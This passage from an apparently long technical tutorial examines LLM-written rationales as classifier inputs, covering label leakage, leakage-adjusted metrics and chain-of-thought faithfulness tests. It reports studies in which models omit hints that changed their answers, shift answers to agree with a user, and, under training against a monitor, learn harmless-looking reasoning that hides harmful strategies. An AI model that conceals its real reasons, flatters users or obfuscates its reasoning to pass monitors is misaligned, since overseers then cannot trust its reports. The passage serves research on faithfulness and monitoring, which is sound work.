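which programmers can estimate by training one classifier on the text and another on the text with the rationale, then subtracting their average penalties on the test set. In theory it can't be negative, because the definition requires V to include predictors that ignore the extra input. In practice a poor rationale can still make a classifier worse, as Falcon-7b's did on two of the stance datasets.

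### Changing the words of a fixed rationale

Rationales may help by making information usable, but that leaves open which features of their wording have this effect. In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a rationale for each question, inserted it into a second model's conversation, and asked that model for only the letter of the answer. After deleting sentences that declared the answer, such as "therefore the correct option is C", they changed the rationale's wording and measured the effect on the second model's accuracy.

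The paper's main configuration used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write the rationales and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, to answer. The table shows accuracy on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten answer options each.

| Text inserted before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9 |
| Full rationale | 83.9 |
| Rationale with its sentences shuffled | 83.1 |
| Rationale cut into two-word blocks, then shuffled | 76.5 |
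| Rationale with all its words shuffled | 66.5 |

Nearly half of the 33-point gain in the table remained when the words were in random order, and the order of the sentences hardly mattered. The results were similar on two other question sets, LogiQA and MedQA.

Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit comes from relevant words and which words are adjacent, rather than from the argument as a whole, but keeping blocks of two or three words together was not always enough. When Qwen2.5-14B was given its own rationales on MMLU-Pro, three-word blocks recovered only 35% of the gap between shuffled words and intact text, while five-word blocks recovered 81%. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 42% and 92%.

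Several controls tested whether the second model was just copying the answer:

- Deleting the sentences that declared the answer, which made up about 3–11% of the words, had little or no effect on accuracy.
- Deleting the correct answer's value everywhere, including inside equations, caused a moderate drop, but most of the gain remained.
- Replacing that value with the value of a wrong option caused a larger drop, though the model seldom switched to the option that the new value pointed to.
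- Replacing the rationale with a Wikipedia passage of similar topic and length produced almost no gain, and sometimes a small loss.

The Wikipedia control makes it unlikely that topical vocabulary alone explains the results. But the first model, unlike the writer of an encyclopedia article, was trying to answer the question. It picked out the relevant concepts and calculated intermediate results, and those remain in the text after shuffling. The first model may therefore have needed to work through the problem to choose those words, even though the experiment shows that the second model didn't need the argument in order.

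*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were similarly tolerant of shuffling but depended more on the stated answer. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.3% with its original reasoning, 90.9% with the lines shuffled and 62.2% with the words shuffled. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered accuracy to 73.3%. The stated answer probably matters more here because these problems have no list of options, so the model has to produce the number itself. Order mattered much more for programming problems, where shuffling the words lowered OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3%.

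The order of steps also seems to matter more when a model learns to write reasoning than when it reads reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that corrupting 70% of the digits in the training examples lowered average performance by only 4.3 points, while shuffling, deleting or inserting steps lowered it far more.

All these experiments involved answering questions or solving problems, and none trained a downstream classifier on the altered rationales, so results for stance detection could easily differ. If the words in ChatGPT's rationale about a tweet against Jeb Bush and in favour of Hillary Clinton were shuffled, the rationale would also fit a tweet with the opposite view, and a classifier would have to work out the stance from the tweet. But if most rationales about a topic contain telltale words such as "mocks" or "supports", word counts might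 be enough to identify the stance.

### Label leakage

A classifier may also benefit from a rationale because of label leakage, where the rationale contains or implies the label and the classifier copies it. The summit rationale leaks the label twice, first in the claim that someone who complains of too little action "wants more", which is nearly the label itself, and then in its ending, "the verdict is 'for'". "The praise is sarcastic" does not reveal the label by itself, since campaigners and sceptics can both be sarcastic, but it would become a hint if most sarcastic posts in the training set had the same label.

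The rationale leaks the generating model's verdict, which may be wrong. A classifier can legitimately score well by copying that verdict, but it doesn't need the rest of the rationale to do so.

Estimates of how often explanations give away the label, known as leakage, depend on how researchers measure it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a search of human-written explanations for words that refer to the label, such as "addiction" or "addicted", which found them in 5.6% of experts' explanations and 8% of novices'. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead counted an explanation as leaking if a trained language model could predict the label from the explanation alone. By that test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% in e-SNLI. The datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable,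 but a keyword search would miss phrases that hint at the label without naming it, such as "wants more".

Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the conclusion obvious. They wanted to measure what else the explanation contributed. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a second model as an observer that tries to predict the first model's output, which corresponds to the verdict rather than the gold label. Each example scores 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages:

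LAS = (d_leaking + d_non-leaking) / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 rationales about summit posts leak the verdict. For those 900, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% with the post alone to 98% with the rationale added, a gain of 28 points. For the other 100, it falls from 60% to 50%. The average gain across all posts is 24.2 points, but LAS is only 9 points because it weights the two groups equally.

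Adjusting for leakage can change the ranking of explanations considerably. On e-SNLI, an observer given one model's explanations predicted that model's outputs correctly 93.7% of the time. But the explanations' leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was −15.8, because those that didn't leak the output tended to mislead the observer. Human explanations scored 4.3.

LAS removes only part of the effect of leakage. In the leaking group, the observer can usually get the answer from the explanation alone, so the gain there mostly reflects how often the observer couldn't get it from the input alone. The non-leaking group may be very small, and if every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined.

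Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, took a different approach, based on conditional V-information. They compare each rationale with a "vacuous" one, b, which merely combines the input and the label in a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For the summit post, it might be "This post about the glaciers and the summit supports climate action." The score is

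REV = −log g′(y | b) + log g(y | r, b)

where g′ is a model trained to predict the label from b, and g is one trained on b and the rationale together. A rationale that only restates the label should score about zero, while one that also explains the sarcasm should score higher.

The difficulty is that b already contains the label. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its penalty is 0.01, so no rationale can score above 0.01, however informative it is. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this on yes/no questions with human-written supporting facts. They altered the facts in several ways and compared existing measures with their own:

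| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Supporting facts plus a sentence stating the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only a sentence stating the answer | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters. The bare answer scored highest on REV. On RORA, the facts scored similarly with and without the answer, and the two rationales without supporting facts scored much lower.

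To compute RORA, the researchers train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone and find the words it relies on most. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. The researchers then train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for using anything that changes between them. The score is how much the rationale still improves label prediction over the input alone.

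This procedure would probably discount both "for" and "wants more" in the summit rationale. But "wants more" is also the conclusion of the argument, and any rationale that argues for a label has to come close to stating that label. Measures of this kind are useful for judging whether a rationale supplies reasons, but less useful for judging whether it can improve a classifier's score.

### When the true label is in the prompt

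A more serious leak occurs if the prompt for the rationale includes the gold label. The model then samples from p(r | x, y), so the rationale can contain information about the label that the text doesn't. Telling the model not to hint at the label, as Dhaini and colleagues did, can't restore the independence that the argument depends on. If the label is "for", the model may write about the delegates doing too little, and if it is "against", about people who fret over glaciers. A classifier can learn to predict the label from that difference even if neither rationale mentions it.

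The gold label can affect which rationales the classifier gets even when nobody puts it in the prompt. For instance, a programmer might sample rationales until one reaches the correct verdict and discard the rest. That can be a reasonable way to build training data, but if the programmer also does it for the test set, the test score will be too high, because in real use there is no gold label to select with.

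A score higher than the text allows is a warning sign. Suppose that, for every post, 10% of equally careful annotators would give the less common label, and that the dataset records one annotator's choice. No classifier that depends only on the text can then exceed 90% accuracy on average. If adding rationales raises accuracy to 96% on a large test set, some information about the labels has almost certainly come from outside the text. Researchers rarely know the limit this precisely, so a more practical check is to give the generating model a randomly chosen label for each test post and see whether the downstream classifier's output changes to match it.

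A system can also write rationales for particular labels without knowing which label is right. Hase and colleagues tested a system that writes one explanation for every possible label and then has a classifier choose among them. *NILE* (2020) describes another such system, for natural language inference. For the summit post, a system like this would write one rationale supporting "for" and one supporting "against", whatever the gold label was.

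### A ladder of controls

A programmer can find out what the written words add by training several classifiers, each with a slightly different input. The programmer should use the same posts and labels for all of them but choose the penalty strength γ separately for each. The scores below are invented examples for 1,000 test posts about climate action.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%), invented |
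|---|---|
| Word counts of the post | 66 |
| Embedding of the post | 74 |
| Prompt-end state | 79 |
| Verdict alone | 76 |
| Full rationale | 84 |
| Rationale without its verdict | 82 |
| Another post's rationale, without its verdict | 80 |

In the last three rows, the generating model reads the post and then that row's rationale, and the classifier's input is the model's hidden state at the last token.

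Word counts show how much of the task can be done from vocabulary alone. If they had scored 83%, other methods would have had little to add. Two other methods improve on word counts without any written reasoning. The embedding adds 8 points, presumably because it represents the meaning of the post better. The prompt-end state adds another 5, which could be due to the generating model's size, its background knowledge or the question in its prompt.

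The full rationale scores 8 points higher than the verdict alone, so the classifier is doing more than copying or relabelling verdicts. That gap isn't evidence that the reasoning helped, because the prompt-end state also scores higher than the verdict, and Cox and colleagues found that on some tasks this state already contains the model's answer. The gain from writing the rationale is Δ, the full rationale's score minus the prompt-end state's, which is 5 points.

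The last two rows break down those 5 points. Removing the verdict lowers the score by 2 points. Substituting another post's rationale lowers it by 2 more, and those 2 points depend on the rationale being about this post. The remaining 1 point comes from having any rationale of the right kind, and might be due to the extra tokens or the general style.

If the programmer picks the other post at random, its rationale will often argue for the wrong side, and accuracy may fall simply because the classifier copies that side's conclusion. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after a random swap to about the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight possibilities. This shows that the system depended on the rationale, but it doesn't show which part mattered. Choosing another post with the same verdict keeps the conclusion fixed and changes the details. The programmer has to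 match posts on the verdict because matching on the gold label would leak that label to the classifier.

In *NILE*, swapping explanations showed that one version of the system depended little on whether they matched the sentences being classified. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written for the same label and a different pair of sentences, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. Deleting the explanations lowered it to 33.8%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The classifier mostly needed the explanation's form to tell it which label to consider, and could judge the sentences for itself. When the researchers trained another version with mismatched explanations as negative examples, swapping lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%.

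They swapped the explanations only at test time, which shows what an existing classifier depends on, although some of the drop in performance may come from the input being unfamiliar. The ladder trains a new classifier for each row, which shows how well a classifier could do with that input, even if the original classifier used something else.

If the programmer deletes the words "the verdict is 'for'" from a rationale, the hidden state at the end may still contain the verdict, because the model can work it out from the remaining text. To test the words themselves, the programmer can re-encode the edited rationale with a separate model that doesn't receive the post. Comparing that vector with word counts from the same rationale as classifier inputs would show whether the classifier needs anything beyond the rationale's vocabulary.

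Another control replaces the rationale with meaningless tokens, which give the model the same number of positions to compute with but no content. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used blank sequences of equal length to investigate why training on rationales sometimes made models worse. Models trained with the blanks performed about as well as models trained on labels alone, so the harm came from the content of the rationales rather than the extra computation. If blanks gave the full 5-point gain in the ladder, the content of the rationales would be irrelevant to it.

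Differences of 1 or 2 points also need a check against chance. Because the classifiers label the same posts, the check uses only the posts that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test posts, only the classifier with the post's own rationale is right on 60, and only the one with a swapped rationale is right on 40. McNemar's test, which Wang and Wei used for their comparisons, gives (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. With 200 test posts and the same proportions, the counts would be 12 and 8 and the result would be 0.8, far too low to rule out chance.

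## Does the rationale describe how the language model decided?

The rationale about the summit post attributes the verdict "for" to sarcasm about a summit that did too little. But the generating model may output "for" whenever a post mentions glaciers. The rationale would then be unfaithful, even if every sentence in it were true of the post.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation that produced the output. A causal abstraction is a simplified account that keeps the important causes and the relations between them. A faithful rationale therefore doesn't have to describe every hidden state, but if the word "glaciers" determined the verdict, the rationale has to include that.

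Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Correctness is also separate. Suppose the model follows the glacier rule and writes, "The post mentions glaciers, so the verdict is 'for'." This rationale is faithful and its verdict matches the gold label, but few readers would find it convincing. The argument about sarcasm is more plausible and might help a downstream classifier more, but it would misdescribe how the model decided.

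### Four requirements for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements. The table applies a simple test of each to the summit rationale.

| Requirement | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the verdict | Change "The praise is sarcastic" to "The praise is sincere" and see whether the verdict changes |
| Causal dependence | The verdict results from the reasoning rather than from something else | Replace the whole argument with one for "against" and see whether the model still chooses "for" |
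| Completeness | The reasoning includes every critical cause | Swap the order of the two labels in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes without any mention of the order |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic | Read the argument and check whether each step follows |

A changed verdict is more informative than an unchanged one. The summit rationale gives two reasons for the verdict "for": the sarcasm and the complaint that the summit did too little. If either is enough for the model, reversing only one won't change the verdict, even though both may be real causes. Barez and colleagues say this kind of redundancy is common in language models. In their example, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They count such a step as causally irrelevant, but the test can't distinguish a step the model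 ignored from one it used when another route gave the same answer.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other requirements. The last step of the summit rationale is that someone who complains of too little action wants more. This is doubtful, because the author might only think that the summit wasted money. That doesn't make the rationale unfaithful, since the model may really have made this inference. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly and say that soundness is not strictly required, yet they also call the four requirements jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate quality that matters to someone who wants to learn from the reasoning.

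### How rationales go wrong

Barez and colleagues identify three common failures from earlier research. One is *bias-driven rationalisation*, in which something in the prompt biases the model towards an answer, and the model writes a rationale for that answer without mentioning the bias. If a user added "I think the author is a sceptic" to the summit prompt, the model might switch to "against" and write that the author is mocking people who worry about glaciers. Barez and colleagues consider such rationales actively misleading. The bias can also come from inside the model. Cox and colleagues steered models' hidden states towards a new answer, and the models wrote reasoning to match.

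In *silent error correction*, a model makes a mistake in its rationale but doesn't carry it into later steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The right number must come from a computation missing from the text. A careful reader can catch this failure without access to the model, because the steps contradict each other.

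*Latent shortcuts* are harder to catch because the text can be coherent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. The glacier rule would be a shortcut of the same kind. Barez and colleagues regard these rationales as incomplete rather than false, and still useful if other evidence supports them.

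They suggest that the design of transformers makes such failures likely. A model processes many pieces of information in parallel, and several routes may lead to the same answer, but a rationale has to give its steps in order and usually follows a single route.

### How much research depends on faithful rationales

Barez and colleagues wanted to find out how often researchers treat rationales as true accounts anyway. They collected 1,000 arXiv preprints, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. They then had GPT-4o assign each paper to one of five levels based on excerpts such as the abstract, the conclusion and the passages around words like "interpretability".

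| Level | Role of chain of thought in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No claim that it makes the model understandable, or a claim made only in passing | 63.1% |
| 2 | An explanation for human readers, on which nothing else in the paper depends | 15.2% |
| 3 | An account of the model's computation, on which a method depends | 18.6% |
| 4 | The basis of an argument that a system is safe or ready to use | 3.1% |

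The prompt told GPT-4o to suppose it had been proven that chains of thought do not reflect a model's computation, and to identify which of the paper's claims would then be false. A claim that a method can diagnose a model's errors by reading its rationales would be false, while a paper that only praises the model's reasoning as "transparent" would keep its central claims. By this standard, 21.7% of the papers had a central claim that depended on rationales being faithful, including 14 of 35 in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics and 3 of 13 in law and finance. Some of the papers concern classifiers. One presents a detector of rumours in short videos, which its developers called explainable because it writes reasons for its labels.

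The true share may be lower. A human annotator graded 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and their grades were within one level of each other on 80. However, GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator graded lower. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 there, the same share as in the full set, the annotator disagreed with nearly half of those decisions. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought within a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explain the model.

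### Planted hints

The most common test of faithfulness uses hints like those in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The researcher keeps only the cases in which the hint switches the answer to the hinted option. If the model's answers are otherwise stable, the hint must have caused the switch, so a complete rationale should mention it. The usual score is

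mention rate = (switched answers whose rationale mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one experiment, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for new questions, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

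More recent models vary widely in how often they mention the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate was only 53.9% for hints about what the user believed.

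The result also depends on whether the researcher checks the model's reasoning or its final answer. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that followed it. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but a final answer is usually a summary and could omit the hint for that reason alone. A programmer may therefore get a much more complete rationale from the model's full reasoning than from the explanation shown to users. Young also reports that three ways of deciding whether a rationale mentions a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so the measure itself is uncertain.

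These experiments used exam questions, but hints also go unmentioned in text classification. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, the natural language inference dataset behind e-SNLI. A second model read the rationales to detect when a cue inserted into the prompt had changed the verdict, and it caught only 12% of these cases.

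Asking models to be more open about their reasoning has mixed effects. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses, which is not comparable to the rates above because it includes responses that ignored the hint. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Instructing them to look for and report hints raised the rate to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points and the models followed the misleading hints more often. They also reported hints in 68.2% of responses to questions that had none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response like "I notice no hints" could count as a false report.

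When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign of deliberate omission. But the models could still read the prompt when they were asked, so a "yes" may show only that they can find the hint once a question directs them to it.

### Whether an omitted hint proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A rationale compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, so it may describe some of the real causes but leave out the hint. They gave three small models hints on science and general-knowledge questions. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the rationales for switched answers were unfaithful by the usual standard.

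The researchers then applied other tests to the rationales that had failed. In one test, they replaced the rationale with an ellipsis and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. This is good evidence that some of the rationales affected the answer, but in most settings, most of the retested rationales failed both tests.

They also sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the hint would turn up eventually. With Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the single rationales were merely incomplete. But if each rationale has a probability q of mentioning the hint, the probability for k of them is

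1 − (1 − q)^k

which is already 0.89 for q = 0.13 and k = 16. A result near 0.9 is therefore what one would expect if only about one rationale in eight mentioned the hint, and someone who reads a single rationale would usually miss it. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples hardly helped the small models.

Their strongest argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let r be the rationale written without the hint and r_h the one written with it, and let p(x, r) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and rationale r. If x_h is the prompt with the hint, then

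direct effect = p(x_h, r) − p(x, r)

indirect effect = p(x, r_h) − p(x, r)

averaged over many questions. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old rationale. The indirect effect comes from keeping the prompt free of hints and inserting the rationale that the hint produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the professor. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect.

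So the rationales at least partly caused the decisions. Of the four requirements, this supports causal dependence but not completeness. If a hint leads the model to write that the summit's author is mocking people who worry about glaciers, and that sentence then produces the verdict "against", the sentence is a cause of the verdict. But a reader can't learn from it that the model would have written something else without the hint.

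The model that checked the rationales for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of those that existed. The researchers repeated the ellipsis test and one other test on a stricter set that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

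### Edited and truncated reasoning

Besides using hints to check whether a rationale leaves something out, researchers edit the rationale to test whether the model uses what it contains. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the standard edits: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. For the summit post, a researcher might keep only "The praise is sarcastic", or change "mocks" to "admires" and let the model continue from there. A paraphrase should not change the verdict, but the other edits should if the model depends on the text. In the paper's experiments with Claude models, this dependence varied greatly between tasks.

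Later studies measure the change in the verdict's probability, which also registers effects too small to change the verdict:

Δp = P(v | x, r) − P(v | x, r′)

where v is the original verdict and r′ the edited rationale.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that some of the variation arises because models rely more on written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. To test this, they gave four models with four to eight billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages, ranging from English to Yoruba, which has far less text to learn from. They then replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly required knowledge, this affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

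The researchers also looked at questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. On knowledge questions, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, the counts were 73 and 40. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the valid Yoruba answers may be unusual. That would less easily explain why the gap between the languages was larger on knowledge questions.

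A common defence of rationales, made by several researchers whom Barez and colleagues cite, is that on hard problems the written steps are part of the computation because the model can't reach the answer without them. If so, a monitor can learn a lot from the text even if it is incomplete. The defence is weakest for easy judgements about short texts. If a model can recognise the stance of an English post directly, it has little need to write out an argument, so its rationales may be least faithful for the posts it classifies most reliably.

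Barez and colleagues point out that an edit may change the answer because the text is strange rather than because the edited step mattered, since models rarely write a row of dots or suddenly reverse a word's meaning. A model that follows its text closely can also pass every editing test even when the text omits a hint. These tests measure how much the model relies on its rationale, which is only part of what faithfulness requires.

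### Removing knowledge from the model

Another method changes the model instead of the text. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) split a rationale into steps and trained the model to "unlearn" the information in one step at a time, while limiting other changes. They then asked the question again without any reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had apparently needed that information.

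Under the original rule, a whole rationale counts as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer, which is lenient for a rationale with ten steps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, also use a finer score, the share of the T steps that pass:

f = (1/T) Σ 1[v_i ≠ v]

where v_i is the answer after unlearning step i, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, at least half of the rationales from Llama 3.2 3B that had failed the hint test passed the original version of this one. They could apply it only where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

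The method suits steps that state facts, such as "Rest is good for health". Sun and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for mathematics and code, because the same numbers and symbols appear in many other problems, so unlearning them damages more than the step in question. The method would probably also work poorly on the summit rationale, because "The writer mocks delegates" is an observation about one post, and the model has no stored fact about this writer to unlearn.

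Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, worked with hidden states instead. They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few are active, to find which features the two runs shared at the answer position. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

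Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing randomly chosen ones. However, removing the same number of the strongest features had a slightly larger effect still, so the shared features may matter largely because they are strong. The amount of overlap also predicted the effect poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Similar hidden states before and after a rationale are therefore weak evidence that the rationale is faithful. Some of the important features also had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

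### Predicting the model's other verdicts

A faithful account of a decision should help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. If the summit verdict depended on the delegates agreeing only to meet again, changing the post to read "a firm promise to halve emissions next year" should change the verdict, or at least make the model less confident. If the verdict depended on the word "glaciers", the same edit should have no effect.

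Hase and Potts turned this idea into a test. A second model, the simulator, sees the original input x, the rationale r, the verdict v and a changed input x′, and predicts the first model's verdict on x′. The value of the rationale is the difference that it makes to the simulator's accuracy:

accuracy(x, r, v, x′) − accuracy(x, v, x′)

The leakage-adjusted measure of Hase and colleagues has a similar form, but its observer predicts the verdict that the rationale supports. Here that verdict is already known and the simulator has to predict another verdict, so a rationale can't score well just by restating its conclusion.

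Before any special training, gpt-oss-120b's rationales raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points both on SNLI and on a set of questions about justice. The researchers had chosen changed inputs on which the simulator's own answer differed from gpt-oss-120b's, so that the simulator would need to learn something about that model. Rationales thus contain information about a model's behaviour, but in these tests the verdict alone gave the simulator nearly all the information it could use.

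### Training models to write faithful rationales

Hase and Potts then used the simulator to train the generating model. For each question with a cue, the simulator read the rationale and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its rationale to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. The researchers trained the model to produce the successful rationales and avoid the misleading ones, but did not try to make it ignore the cues.

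On SNLI, the share of cue-driven verdicts that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on less than 3% of the others. In one example from another dataset, a user described eating their husband's last doughnut and suggested it was no big deal. The original rationale called it a minor matter. After training, the model wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "Yes", but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model still gave the answer the user wanted, but its rationale now showed why.

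The improvement carried over to new cues and datasets, but not to every kind of influence. The researchers measured detection with the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven verdicts detected and the share of other verdicts correctly not flagged. In Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect.

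Training on cues also didn't improve predictions about more general changes to a question. When the researchers trained on such changes directly, the value of the rationale rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on the justice questions. On two other datasets, the simulator improved only because the model's verdicts became more consistent. A model can evidently learn to report a sentence in the prompt that tells it what to answer, but it's less clear that it can learn to report a habit such as the glacier rule, which isn't stated in the prompt.

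Sun and colleagues examined whether gains on one measure of faithfulness carry over to others. They sampled several rationales per question from three models, scored them on one measure, and trained each model to prefer the high-scoring rationales. They then applied the other measures, including one that compares which input words influence the answer with which influence the rationale. The table shows how often a measure improved after training on a different one.

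| Trained on | Measured with | Dataset | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One editing test | Another editing test | OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One editing test | Another editing test | LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| One editing test | Unlearning | Both | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Editing and input-word tests | OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Editing and input-word tests | LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

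The transfer between editing tests is modest, since about half of the cases would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other measures. Some of the editing tests conflict. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that reacts strongly to changes in its reasoning also reacts to harmless ones. Unlearning was the more dependable target. The average gains were small, at 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on measures with a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the tests is valid, since nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to compare them with.

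Training can also make rationales less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewarded models partly for reasoning that passed a monitor's checks. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. Training a generating model to write rationales that reviewers approve of carries a similar risk, because a rationale can win approval by leaving out the real cause of the model's decision.

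## Explaining the downstream classifier's decision

Suppose the summit rationale is perfectly faithful, so the generating model did conclude "for" because it recognised the sarcasm and inferred that the author wants more action. The rationale then explains the generating model's verdict, but not the final label, because the downstream classifier chooses that label afterwards, using weights the generating model can't access.

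*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that an account of a decision counts as an explanation only if evidence ties it to an explicit target. The target of a faithful rationale is the language model's verdict, so explaining the classifier's label requires separate evidence about the classifier.

### When the verdict and the label differ

On another run, the generating model might write that the author is making fun of people who worry about glaciers, and give the verdict "against". Both rationales could be faithful to the runs that produced them, while the gold label stays "for". If a system shows users the classifier's label with the rationale underneath, there are four possible results:

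| Verdict | Label | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| "for" | "for" | The right label and an argument for it |
| "against" | "against" | The wrong label and an argument for it |
| "against" | "for" | The right label and an argument for the wrong one |
| "for" | "against" | The wrong label and an argument for the right one |

Whenever the language model's verdict differs from the classifier's label, the system displays an argument for a label the classifier did not assign. This happens even when the classifier is right, as Gatto and colleagues' classifier was on 175 test tweets that ChatGPT got wrong.

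If the argument and the label don't match, the user can at least see that something is missing. Agreement can be more misleading, because the argument looks like the reason for the label even if the classifier relied on the topic of glaciers. If the argument and the label are both wrong, a programmer might rewrite the prompt to help the generating model recognise sarcasm, but this may not fix the label if the classifier made its own mistake.

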